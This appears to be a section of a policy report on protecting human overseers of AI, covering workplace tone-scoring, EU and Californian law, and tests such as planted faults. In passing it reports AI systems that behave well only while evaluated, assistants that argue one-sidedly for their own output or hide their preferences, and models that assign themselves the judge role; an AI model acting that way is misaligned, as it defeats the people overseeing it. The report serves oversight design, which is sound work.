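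Suppose Ruth's team writes 400 messages a week, of which 60 are negative, and 20 of those describe faults in the loan tool. If the reviewers stop writing those 20 messages, the negative share falls from 15 to about 10.5 per cent. Staff would look happier to their manager, and the developer would see fewer complaints, even though the tool was making the same mistakes.

The reviewers might still discuss the faults over lunch, as the call-centre workers did with their complaints. Their colleagues would then know to be careful with seasonal businesses, but nobody would have a written record to send to the developer, and a new reviewer would have to rediscover the problem.

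Ruth could keep her doubts about the tool to herself and still reject its worst recommendations. But if the sentiment software also reads the written reasons her bank requires for overrides, each rejection could lower her score, while an approval leaves no text to analyse. Masking her doubts would then affect her decisions as well as her messages.

The effect may be weaker for several reasons. Many reviewers have a professional or legal duty to report faults, and some would take pride in doing so however the software scored their tone. A low score might also lead a good manager to ask what is wrong and hear about a fault that would otherwise have gone unreported. Whether reviewers answer honestly depends largely on what happened to the last person who did.

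An experiment could test whether scoring the tone of reviewers' comments suppresses their warnings, weakens their checking, or both. Researchers would give reviewers the same AI outputs, some containing planted faults, and tell a randomly chosen half that software would score their tone. If that half rejected as many faulty outputs as the other half but described fewer faults in writing, the scoring would have suppressed their warnings without weakening their checking. If they also rejected fewer faulty outputs, the scoring would have weakened their checking too.

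## Legal protection for overseers

If Ruth's bank were in the European Union, it could not lawfully use AI to judge her mood from her face or voice, but it could probably score her messages. The EU AI Act, the Union's main law on artificial intelligence, would not stop the bank from disciplining her for overriding the loan tool. The Act's duties to support overseers do not apply yet, and they include no rule against punishing overseers. The EU's Platform Work Directive has such a rule, but it protects only people who oversee the software that manages platform workers, such as food couriers.

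| Rule | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Act: bans on harmful manipulation and on inferring emotions at work | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act: protection for people who report breaches | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act: oversight duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act: oversight duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
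| Platform Work Directive | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 |

### The postponed duty to support overseers

The AI Act's oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, whose faults could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires, among other things, that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret or override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

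Awareness is a low standard, which a developer might try to meet with an on-screen warning even if reviewers kept approving wrong outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the legal implications of naming the bias. One difficulty is that both companies contribute to it, since the developer designs the screen and the deployer sets the workload and targets. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that there is no clear standard for when oversight is effective or when an overseer recognises the bias. Regulators may therefore find it hard to prove that a system with a warning and a stop button breaks the rule.

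According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but remains free to organise its own resources. If the deployer has reason to think that normal use of the system endangers health, safety or rights, it must suspend that use and inform the developer and the authorities. A reviewer's written warning could give the deployer that reason and would then carry legal weight, though some employers might prefer not to receive such warnings.

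The European Union postponed both articles in July 2026, in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The amendment also exempts systems on the market before the new dates unless their design changes significantly. If a developer sells one unit in time, later units of the same model are exempt too. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

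Ruth may therefore never benefit from these articles. National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses postponed to December 2027, but the Act's high-risk list covers the creditworthiness of people, not companies, so a tool that assesses only incorporated businesses might not qualify. If her tool does qualify and has been on sale since 2025, the bank can keep using it under the old rules until its design changes significantly. It is unclear whether replacing the AI model behind an unchanged screen would be such a change.

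Until then, employers must take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Individual countries can keep or pass laws that protect workers better, under a clause reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### The ban on harmful manipulation

The ban on manipulative AI already applies. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which must hold:

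- A company sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or have that effect, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The guidelines can cover manipulation that nobody intended. They recognise that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its data or from training on human feedback, as the flattering version of ChatGPT did to some extent. But they exclude incidental manipulation if the developer has taken suitable precautions.

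In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system learns to recognise when people are evaluating it, stops misbehaving during the test and resumes afterwards. The Commission considers this deceptive, and possibly banned if significant harm is reasonably likely.

Lawful persuasion falls outside the ban. The Commission describes a persuasive system as one that is open about its objectives, gives relevant and accurate information, and leaves people able to judge for themselves. The agents in the coin-flip trial did not meet this description because they hid that their preferences were random. But both methods in each choice were sound, so following the agent was unlikely to cause significant harm and the ban would probably not apply. The law prohibits certain harmful results of manipulation, and a reviewer can lose her independence without any of them occurring.

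### Does the emotion ban cover messages?

The Act also bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly, so the ban also covers contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants. A call centre may not use webcams or voice analysis to track its staff's anger, though it may track its customers' anger. The software that scored a teacher's face and voice during her online lessons would be illegal in the EU.

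The Act does not make clear whether the ban covers written messages. The ban refers to "AI systems to infer emotions" and does not mention biometric data. Elsewhere, the Act defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that uses biometric data, meaning data derived from a person's body or physical behaviour. The Commission argues that the ban should have the same scope as the Act's other rules on emotion recognition, which use that definition. On this reading, an employer may use AI to infer Ruth's emotions from the content of her messages but not from her typing rhythm, which is biometric data.

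A court could disagree with the Commission, because lawmakers left the defined term out of the ban. The Act also justifies the ban partly by the imbalance of power between employer and worker, which is the same when the employer scores messages. But the Commission also argues that courts should read the bans narrowly because violations carry the Act's highest fines. Text-based sentiment analytics is therefore probably outside the ban, although EU data-protection law still applies to it.

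The exceptions are narrow. The medical exception covers certified therapeutic devices, but not software that looks for burnout or monitors general stress. The safety exception covers threats to life and health, such as a distracted worker operating a dangerous machine, and the employer may not reuse the data to assess performance. An AI company could not use the safety exception merely because the staff it monitors work on AI safety. Fatigue counts as a physical state rather than an emotion, so the ban does not cover software that detects only fatigue.

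Breaking either ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the guidelines are not binding and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement. The EU's AI Office gained powers to enforce the bans in August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

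### Overseers of platform work

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers workers on digital labour platforms, which organise paid work for customers and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. Article 7 bars platforms from using these systems to process any personal data on a worker's emotional or psychological state. The rule is not limited to biometric data, so it also covers such data drawn from written messages. Platforms may not process data about workers' private conversations either.

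The Directive most obviously benefits couriers and drivers, but it also covers online work and the self-employed, so it probably protects annotators who check AI-generated labels through a crowdwork platform.

Article 10 protects the people a platform assigns to oversee its automated decisions about workers, such as an employee of a delivery company who reinstates couriers after software has wrongly suspended their accounts. She must have the competence, training and authority to do her job, including the authority to override the software. Unlike the AI Act, the article also protects her from dismissal, disciplinary measures and "other adverse treatment" for doing it. The annotator would not qualify, because she checks a client's AI rather than software that manages platform workers.

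The overseer might still struggle to enforce her protection. If a courier shows facts suggesting that a platform dismissed him for using his rights under the Directive, the platform usually has to prove that it had another reason. That rule covers people who perform platform work, but the overseer is usually an ordinary employee of the platform. Unless national law gives her the same advantage, she may have to prove why the platform punished her.

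The Directive gave EU countries until 2 December 2026 to pass the necessary laws, and it is not yet clear how many did so. A directive generally binds governments, not private employers, so in a country that is late, an overseer employed by a private platform would struggle to enforce Article 10 against the company.

### Reporting a breach in the EU

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*). These rules prohibit retaliation and cover contractors and suppliers as well as employees, though some countries may be late in applying them to AI, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The AI Office also has an encrypted reporting tool. People who use it should normally receive feedback within three months, according to eucrim's *Commission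 Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

A reviewer gains this protection only if she reports a breach of the law. Rejecting a recommendation does not qualify, because it is a judgment about one output. The postponement also leaves her with less to report, because her employer's duty to give its reviewers real authority does not yet apply.

### SB 53 and monitoring laws in American states

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, protects some overseers inside AI companies. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That description fits many safety testers, but outside contractors may not qualify.

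The developer may not retaliate against such an employee for disclosing what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. She can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, her manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates.

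Most faults that reviewers find are far smaller. SB 53 would not protect a tester who reports that a model gives poor advice on loans, though California's general whistleblower law might if she reasonably believed that the advice broke the law.

State laws on workplace monitoring mostly require employers to disclose it. In New York, private employers must tell new employees in writing if they monitor email, internet use or phone calls, and get a signed or electronic acknowledgement. Connecticut and Delaware also require notice. These laws do not stop an employer from scoring the tone of the messages it collects. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects voiceprints or scans of facial geometry. This requirement could restrict some emotion AI, but not software that only analyzes text.

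### A reviewer disciplined for a high override rate

Suppose Ruth's bank gives her a written warning for her high override rate.

The AI Act does not ban the warning, but national employment law might if the bank can't show a fair reason for it. The bank would have a good case if it had checked her overrides and found that most were wrong, but a poor one if it knew only that she overrode more often than her colleagues.

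The law will be less clear if Article 26 comes to apply to Ruth's tool. She could argue that she lacks the "necessary authority" to override the tool if the bank punishes her for doing so. The bank would reply that it is free to organise its own resources. No court has decided between these arguments.

The overseer at the delivery company is better protected. Once her country has put Article 10 into law, her employer may not discipline her for reinstating couriers as part of her job. The article makes no explicit exception for careless work, so national courts may have to decide whether the company can still discipline someone who reinstates every courier without reading the files.

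A safety tester at a Californian AI developer falls somewhere between the two. If she failed a model because it could help someone build a biological weapon and told her manager so in writing, her verdict could also count as a disclosure protected by SB 53. The law does not protect her merely for failing a high proportion of models.

### A message-scoring tool used on a safety team

An AI developer with an office in the EU starts scoring the mood of its safety team's chat messages, and managers see each person's average score.

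The AI Act probably allows the software if it infers emotions only from text. It becomes illegal if the developer also uses tone of voice from video calls, facial expressions or typing rhythm to infer them. Reporting only team averages would not make it lawful, because the guidelines also treat tools that track the emotional tone of a team's video calls as banned. If annotators on the project work through a digital labour platform, the Platform Work Directive bars the platform from scoring their mood even from text, subject to national implementing law.

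From December 2027, the tool will probably count as high-risk if the developer uses it to evaluate staff, because the Act lists systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. The developer would then have to tell the team before using the tool and assign someone to oversee it, unless the exemption for older systems applied.

In New York, the employer could score the messages after giving notice. In California, scoring them would probably not count as retaliation under SB 53 by itself. But if a tester's warning about a catastrophic risk lowered her score, and the employer denied her a promotion because of the score, she could argue that it had punished her for the warning. The employer might reply that it had rewarded a positive attitude, and it is unclear which argument would succeed.

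### A vendor's assistant that argues for its own output

Ruth's tool answers her doubt about the bakery with four paragraphs in favour of the loan. If the facts are accurate and she knows the tool is defending its own recommendation, the reply is probably lawful persuasion, even though it does not address the expiring contract.

The ban could apply if the assistant invents a repayment record or has learned to distract reviewers from weaknesses in an application. Accurate statements are not a complete defence. The Commission's guidelines cite rulings under EU consumer law that even correct information can mislead if its presentation distorts a person's decision.

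The harm condition would still be hard to meet. The guidelines recognise financial harm, and a baker left with a debt she can't repay might well suffer enough to qualify. But one bad loan would be weak evidence that the tool is reasonably likely to cause such harm. A pattern across thousands of loans would be much stronger evidence, but Ruth sees only her own files, so the bank or the vendor would have to look for it.

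Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a national authority. If the vendor built both the assistant and the model behind it, the AI Office would usually handle the case.

If Article 14 comes to apply to the tool, the vendor will also have to help reviewers stay aware of automation bias. An assistant that answers every doubt with a case for approval seems to work against that aim, but the article does not prohibit one-sided arguments. The vendor might comply by adding a reminder that the tool can be wrong, without changing the four paragraphs Ruth reads.

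## Ways to keep reviewers independent, and how to test them

The law leaves most decisions about a reviewer's working conditions to her employer, so Ruth's bank would have to protect her judgement mainly by how it organises her work. Mitchell and colleagues propose a long list of measures for people who oversee AI agents, from recording a verdict in advance to rotating staff. Some are based on experiments in medicine and other fields, but the paper doesn't test them.

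Mitchell and colleagues recommend using several measures together. A prompt asking Ruth to reconsider won't help much if she is too tired to think, so the bank also needs measures that don't depend on her alertness, such as breaks, rotation and planted faults.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If Ruth records her verdict before the tool shows its recommendation, the recommendation can't influence that verdict. The bank also gets a record of how often she changes her mind after seeing the recommendation.

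People seem to be influenced less by a suggested answer when they see it after the evidence. In a preregistered experiment reported in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), participants estimated a quantity after reading background material, and saw a suggested number either before or after the material. When the number came first, the average estimate lay 51 per cent of the way from that number to the true value, compared with 68 per cent when it came afterwards. The paper reports a standardised effect of 0.52, but its averages and spreads imply about 0.8, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size. The experiment supports showing the AI's answer late, but it doesn't test the value of recording a verdict first, because nobody wrote down an estimate before seeing the number.

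Recording a verdict before seeing the AI's doesn't stop a reviewer from shifting towards it afterwards. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample, then saw an AI's estimate and moved their own about halfway towards it on average.

Judging before seeing the AI's advice can also backfire when the AI repeats the reviewer's mistake. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI advice that matched a pathologist's wrong estimate reinforced it, which the researchers called "false confirmation". Time pressure unexpectedly weakened the effect. People can also cling to their first answer. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, cadets and members of the general public identified an object and then received AI advice that contradicted them. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

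The bank can use the recorded verdicts to check what Ruth's review adds. Suppose the tool contradicts her first verdict on 40 old applications with known outcomes. The tool is right on 24 of them and Ruth on 16. She switches to the tool's verdict on 20 of the 24 it got right and 12 of the 16 it got wrong, so she ends up right on 24. That is better than her original 16, but always following the tool would also have given her 24.

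Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer takes time because the reviewer has to do the work the AI was supposed to save. Under pressure, she may enter a token verdict to reach the next screen. A bank could limit the extra time by requiring a first verdict on a random tenth of files, which would also keep its reviewers in practice. An engineer can't write 500 lines of code before reading an agent's version, but she can write down the result she expects and what would make her reject the work.

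### Friction and warnings

Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's answer is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt quick acceptance and make people think. Others add a delay or have reviewers consider why the AI might be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking questions at important moments, such as "what evidence would change your mind?"

*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises mixed evidence on forcing functions. In single decisions, they have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations of the AI's answer. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task. But three forcing functions failed to reduce the AI's influence on 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly those who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *AI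 Watchdog* also reports no known test of forcing functions against manipulative design in long AI conversations. Ruth's situation, when her tool argues back, is closer to those conversations than to a single decision.

Guided reflection has shown some promise. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. But the reflection questions work only if people answer them seriously, and a reviewer who sees the same question 60 times a day will soon paste in the same reply.

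*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that in earlier research, the measures that best reduced overreliance were often the ones people found most frustrating or cumbersome. A vendor that competes on convenience therefore has little reason to add such measures unless customers ask for them.

When an employer adds work to a review, which decisions require that work matters as much as how much is added. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that annotators corrected fewer of an AI's errors when each correction took extra effort. Ruth's bank creates the same problem by requiring a written reason only when she overrides the AI. It could ask for a short reason whether she agrees with the AI or overrides it, or ask for one only when she approves a large loan.

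Warnings take less time and effort than friction, but they lose their effect if most of them are false. Suppose software warns about 80 per cent of faulty outputs and 10 per cent of sound ones, and 20 outputs in 1,000 are faulty. It will issue 16 correct warnings and 98 false ones, so about six in seven will be false. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using an automated aid. It also describes errors of omission, in which people miss problems the aid didn't flag. A reviewer who trusts the warnings may therefore pass the four faulty outputs that triggered none. A general reminder that "AI can make mistakes" is weaker still, because it is the same on every file.

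### Checking elsewhere and hearing both cases

When a reviewer checks a claim outside the conversation, the AI can't argue with her. For example, Ruth could read the bakery's contract and phone the customer to ask about renewal. Walsh reports that the researchers who studied GPT-4's replies to consultants recommend this kind of checking, along with asking the AI for neutral answers instead of confident narratives. They based this advice on the sessions they observed and didn't test it.

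Outside checks are slow, and they fail if the outside source depends on the same AI. A contract summary in the bank's records isn't an independent check if the loan tool wrote it. Asking the tool for neutral wording may change only the tone of its answer. It could drop the confident phrasing and still leave out the contract that ends in spring.

A stronger remedy for one-sidedness is to have the AI argue for each option, which the agent in the coin-flip trial rarely did. Mitchell and colleagues similarly suggest that an agent offer alternatives before an important step, rather than a single recommendation to accept or reject. For the bakery's loan, the tool would have to write its best case for refusal as well as approval.

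Having the AI argue for both options doubles the reading, and the AI may write a weak case for the option it would not recommend. When one option is plainly bad, giving both equal space can make the bad one look reasonable. The order of the two cases may also matter, so the software should choose it at random. A trial could have some reviewers read one case and others read both, then compare how many faults each group catches.

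### Scores, rewards and rotation

Mitchell and colleagues recommend replacing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny with rewards for good oversight. For Ruth, that would mean taking the amber override figure off her dashboard and not showing her manager any mood score the bank has for her.

But some of the same data can reveal failing oversight. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, or whether a reviewer stops asking for more information when the stakes rise. They also suggest checking whether the agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as reviewers tire, which might mean it is adapting to their weaker attention. They warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, that employers could reuse the data to judge staff, and that any such measure can become a target.

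One compromise is to give the data to a small audit team outside the reviewers' chain of command. The team would show each reviewer her own figures and give managers only pooled results. This would make it harder for managers to identify a careless reviewer, and with only three reviewers, managers might still be able to identify individuals from the pooled results. The arrangement also fails if the audit team reports to the executive who bought the AI system.

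Rewarding high override rates would reverse the problem, since a reviewer could earn a bonus by rejecting sound work. If the bank wants to reward anything, it should reward correct decisions on cases whose answers it knows, counting both missed faults and wrong rejections as errors.

Rotation moves reviewers between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. It gives tired people a change and preserves skills, and a newcomer may notice a fault her predecessor had stopped seeing. But it also sacrifices expertise, because someone who has just moved from mortgages may not know how a farm earns money. Rotation also offers limited protection against persuasion. The analysts in the coin-flip trial followed their agent's preferences after about an hour with it, so a fresh reviewer with the same assistant may soon hold the same views.

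### One accountable person

When several people can stop a system, each may assume that someone else will. The bank could therefore name one person who is responsible for the loan tool and can suspend it. Ruth would then know whom to warn about seasonal income.

Clear roles also matter to reviewers. In workshops that Faas and colleagues ran on an AI grader, participants often checked every test, found this ineffective and frustrating, and asked for a clearer account of their responsibilities. If the accountable person decides which files need close reading, reviewers don't each have to guess.

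Naming someone as responsible for an AI tool can do harm if she has no real power. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to do so. The named person needs a budget and the authority to switch the tool off, and she shouldn't earn a bonus based on how many staff use it.

### Who supplies the reviewer's assistant

If a reviewer's only AI assistant comes from the developer of the system she is checking, she has no second opinion from a party with different interests. Her organisation should therefore provide at least one assistant from another supplier, or a way to work without an assistant.

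AI models may steer organisations towards a single supplier. In an experiment described in *The Quiet Bundling*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex each received 30 scenarios that called for an evaluation system, in areas including clinical trials and AI safety review. Each tended to give itself the most authoritative role. Newer models have replaced both, but an organisation that asks an agent to design its review process should still check which model the agent chose as the judge.

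Using a second supplier costs money and gives another company access to sensitive files. It may also provide less independence than it seems to, because many products with different names run on the same few models, so the buyer has to ask which model each product uses.

### Critic models

Critic models are AI systems that look for faults in another system's work. Walsh reports a recommendation to run such "judge agents" alongside deployed AI systems, so that criticism doesn't depend on a person asking an occasional question. A critic can read every line of an agent's log, which no human reviewer has time to do.

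A critic may share the flaws of the system it criticises, and a high overall score doesn't rule that out. A bank testing a critic should therefore judge it by how many faults it catches that the bank's reviewers miss. Suppose the bank plants 100 faults, and the reviewers and the critic each catch 70. If the critic catches 24 of the 30 that the reviewers missed, together they catch 94. If it catches only 6 of those 30, together they catch 76, and the critic has added little protection.

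The critic may also share an owner with the system it reviews. Their developer could make the critic lenient on purpose, or do so unintentionally by tuning it to annoy customers less. But models don't always favour their own family. In *Do LLMs have opinions about other LLMs*, AI reviewers read code labelled with the name of the model that supposedly wrote it. One reviewer, Qwen3.6-27B, strongly preferred Anthropic's names and ranked its own family last. Another was hardest on code labelled as the work of Google's Gemma models, changing 34 of 126 decisions from merging the code to testing it first. An organisation can prevent this bias by hiding the author's name from the critic, though the critic might still recognise a model's style.

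An AI reviewer from another company can make work worse if it is allowed to edit that work. LeadDev's *Your AI-coding agents might need an org chart* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which Claude wrote code and OpenAI's Codex reviewed it. The share of solutions that passed fell from 91.4 to 82.8 per cent after the review. Codex fixed 3 failures but broke 13 correct solutions, which is consistent with a test of about 116 tasks. The cost more than doubled, and the work took nearly three times as long. The experiment covers only one pairing, but it is a reason to let reviewers raise objections and leave the changes to someone else.

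Reviewers can also defer to a critic. If the critic approves nearly everything, Ruth may start to treat "no objections" as a reason to stop reading. She should record her own verdict before she sees the critic's, and the bank should include cases the critic got wrong in its tests.

### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators don't depend on the developer for a salary or promotion. They can test both the system and its in-house reviewers, and a manager would find it harder to test the reviewers fairly. AI developers have particular reason to use outside evaluators because in-house reviewers often hold shares in the company.

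Independent evaluators need access to private data, as well as money. An evaluator who sees only a demonstration can't judge how the system behaves in actual use. Even when an evaluator has good access, the public may not be able to check the result, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed. An evaluator that wants another contract, or access to the next model, may also soften its conclusions. It would help to agree in advance that the evaluator can publish its main findings, and to have someone other than the product team choose and pay it.

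### Rules for auditors, bank model reviewers and data protection officers

Financial auditors have faced a similar conflict of interest for longer. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred the auditors of listed companies from selling them certain other services, including bookkeeping and the design of financial information systems. It also limited the lead audit partner to five years with a client and made a committee of independent directors responsible for appointing the auditor and setting its pay. A 2014 EU regulation made listed companies change the audit firm itself, normally after ten years, though countries may allow extensions. Auditors may not own shares in the companies they audit.

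American bank regulators use the term "effective challenge" for independent criticism of the models banks rely on. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which on 17 April 2026 replaced its 2011 guidance, says this criticism should come from experts with the skill to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about changes. The guidance also mentions conflicts between the teams that develop models and those that validate them. It tells banks to validate vendors' models too, even when the vendor withholds the code or data.

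The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, sets no enforceable standards, and excludes generative and agentic AI. If Ruth's tool combines a conventional credit score with a language model, the guidance would cover the score but not the four paragraphs defending it. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators plan to ask for information about generative and agentic AI, which could lead to further measures.

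The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, requires some organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who advises on the law and monitors compliance. Article 38 bars the organisation from instructing the officer on how to do this work or penalising her for doing it. She reports directly to the highest level of management, and her other duties must not create a conflict of interest. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that such a conflict may exist if those duties include deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data.

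| Profession | What AI overseers could adopt | What doesn't carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Financial auditors | No shares in the company whose system they approve; limited terms; someone other than the product team sets their pay | Auditors have licences and professional bodies, and they give an opinion on a year's accounts rather than on hundreds of outputs a week |
| Bank model reviewers | Skill, independence and the standing to force a change, including for a vendor's system | They validate the model as a whole, whereas Ruth judges single recommendations under time pressure |
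| Data protection officers | No instructions on how to judge, no penalty for judging, and a direct line to the top | They mainly advise, whereas an overseer must be able to reject an output or stop the system |

None of these rules removes every conflict of interest. The audited company still pays its auditor, and a bank still employs the people who challenge its models. The rules also focus on money and reporting lines, which an organisation can check in its records. They don't cover an AI assistant that changes a reviewer's mind during the review, which an organisation would need a test to detect.

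### A test with planted faults

Asking reviewers whether a tool has influenced them is a poor test. Nonalgorithmic reports that in the financial scenarios of the hidden-objective experiment, 79 to 87 per cent of participants called the steering advisers helpful, compared with 97.5 per cent for the neutral one. A satisfaction survey would therefore have shown only a modest drop.

Planting known faults, called seeded errors, in the work under review tests whether reviewers catch them. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a medical precedent in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

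Ruth's bank could use the same method to test whether her tool's arguments make reviewers miss faults. An audit team would take 100 old applications and put one known fault in each, such as income counted twice. It would randomly pick 50 to appear with the tool's usual argument for approval. The other 50 would have the same kind of file and recommendation but no argument. The team would then mix all 100 into the reviewers' ordinary work.

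Suppose reviewers catch 30 of the 50 faults shown with the argument (60 per cent) and 40 of the 50 shown without it (80 per cent). The gap is 20 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much such a gap would vary by chance from one test to another, is

√(0.6 × 0.4/50 + 0.8 × 0.2/50) ≈ 0.089,

or 8.9 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 17.5 points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 38 points. The argument probably does make reviewers miss faults, but the bank can't yet tell whether the effect is trivial or severe.

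To halve the width of the interval, the bank needs four times as many faults, because the width shrinks with the square root of the number of faults. With 400 faults and the same catch rates, the interval would run from about 11 to 29 points. If ten reviewers each handle 40 files a day and one file in 50 contains a planted fault, 100 faults take two and a half weeks and 400 take ten weeks. The bank could finish sooner by planting faults in more of the files, as in the mammogram experiment, but reviewers who find a fault in every third file may start looking harder than usual.

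The formula treats each catch as independent, but results from the same reviewer tend to be similar. Each reviewer should therefore see equal numbers of faults with and without the argument, so that a strict reviewer counts equally in both conditions. The analysis should also account for the remaining similarity within each reviewer's results.

The bank should also plant sound applications, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every faulty one. Suppose reviewers wrongly reject 12 per cent of sound applications without the argument and 4 per cent with it. Their ability to tell faulty from sound applications, *d*′, would then be about 2.0 both times. The argument would have made reviewers more reluctant to reject applications, but no worse at telling the two kinds apart. The bank could respond by changing what it rewards, though it would need to change what the tool shows if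 *d*′ had fallen.

The planted faults have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognise the plants. The software must also intercept every planted file after the decision, so that nobody pays out a loan on it. Managers shouldn't use the results to rank individuals, because a score of 6 out of 10 planted faults has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed faults to trigger a break, a rotation or retraining.

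Gaube and colleagues count both catching errors and taking over when a system fails as parts of effective oversight. The bank could test whether reviewers can take over by switching the tool off for a day and comparing their decisions with known outcomes. This would also give them practice working without the tool.

### Randomising the assistant's preference

Planted faults can't show whether reviewers defer to the assistant when both options are sound. To test for that, the bank can adapt the coin-flip trial. Suppose it accepts two ways of assessing a seasonal business, by average monthly income or by income in the weakest quarter. Software randomly splits 80 applications so that the assistant favours the average on 40 and the weakest quarter on the other 40. If reviewers use the average on 70 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second, the assistant's preference has shifted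 their choices by an estimated 30 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of about 9 to 51 points.

The bank then has to decide how much influence it will accept. It might tolerate 30 points on a choice of format but not on one that decides who gets a loan. It could also repeat the audit with an assistant that argues for both methods to see whether this reduces the effect.

A less intrusive version randomises only whether reviewers see the assistant's advice. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) cites a field experiment in which a judge decided whether to release defendants before trial, with an algorithm's help in some cases, chosen at random. The paper also discusses a "post-period" design, which other researchers developed to study how repeated exposure changes people's responses to online advertisements. The bank could use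 this design by giving half its reviewers a persuasive assistant and half a plain one for three months, then giving everyone the plain one for two weeks. If the groups still differed in those two weeks, the persuasive assistant would have changed how reviewers judge even without its advice on the screen.

The audit involves some deception, as the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues did, so it needs consent. But if Ruth knew which preferences were random, the audit would mostly measure her suspicion. The bank could instead tell reviewers that, over the next six months, the assistant will sometimes favour an acceptable option at random and some files will contain planted faults. This notice might make reviewers more sceptical and hide part of the effect, but it is fairer than secrecy. The assistant should still have to tell the truth and give way when the facts clearly favour the other option.

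Employees may also find it hard to refuse their employer. Reviewers should be able to opt out without explaining why, and someone other than their manager should keep the list of those who do. The bank should promise in writing not to use individual results to decide pay or discipline, and tell reviewers afterwards which preferences were random. In the EU, it usually can't rely on employees' consent as its legal ground for processing their data, because of the imbalance of power, so it would need another ground. In some countries it would also have to consult a works council.

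Loan applicants haven't agreed to take part either. If the two assessment methods would lead to different decisions on a real application, the bank should run the audit on closed files or have a second person decide the case without the assistant before anyone hears the result.
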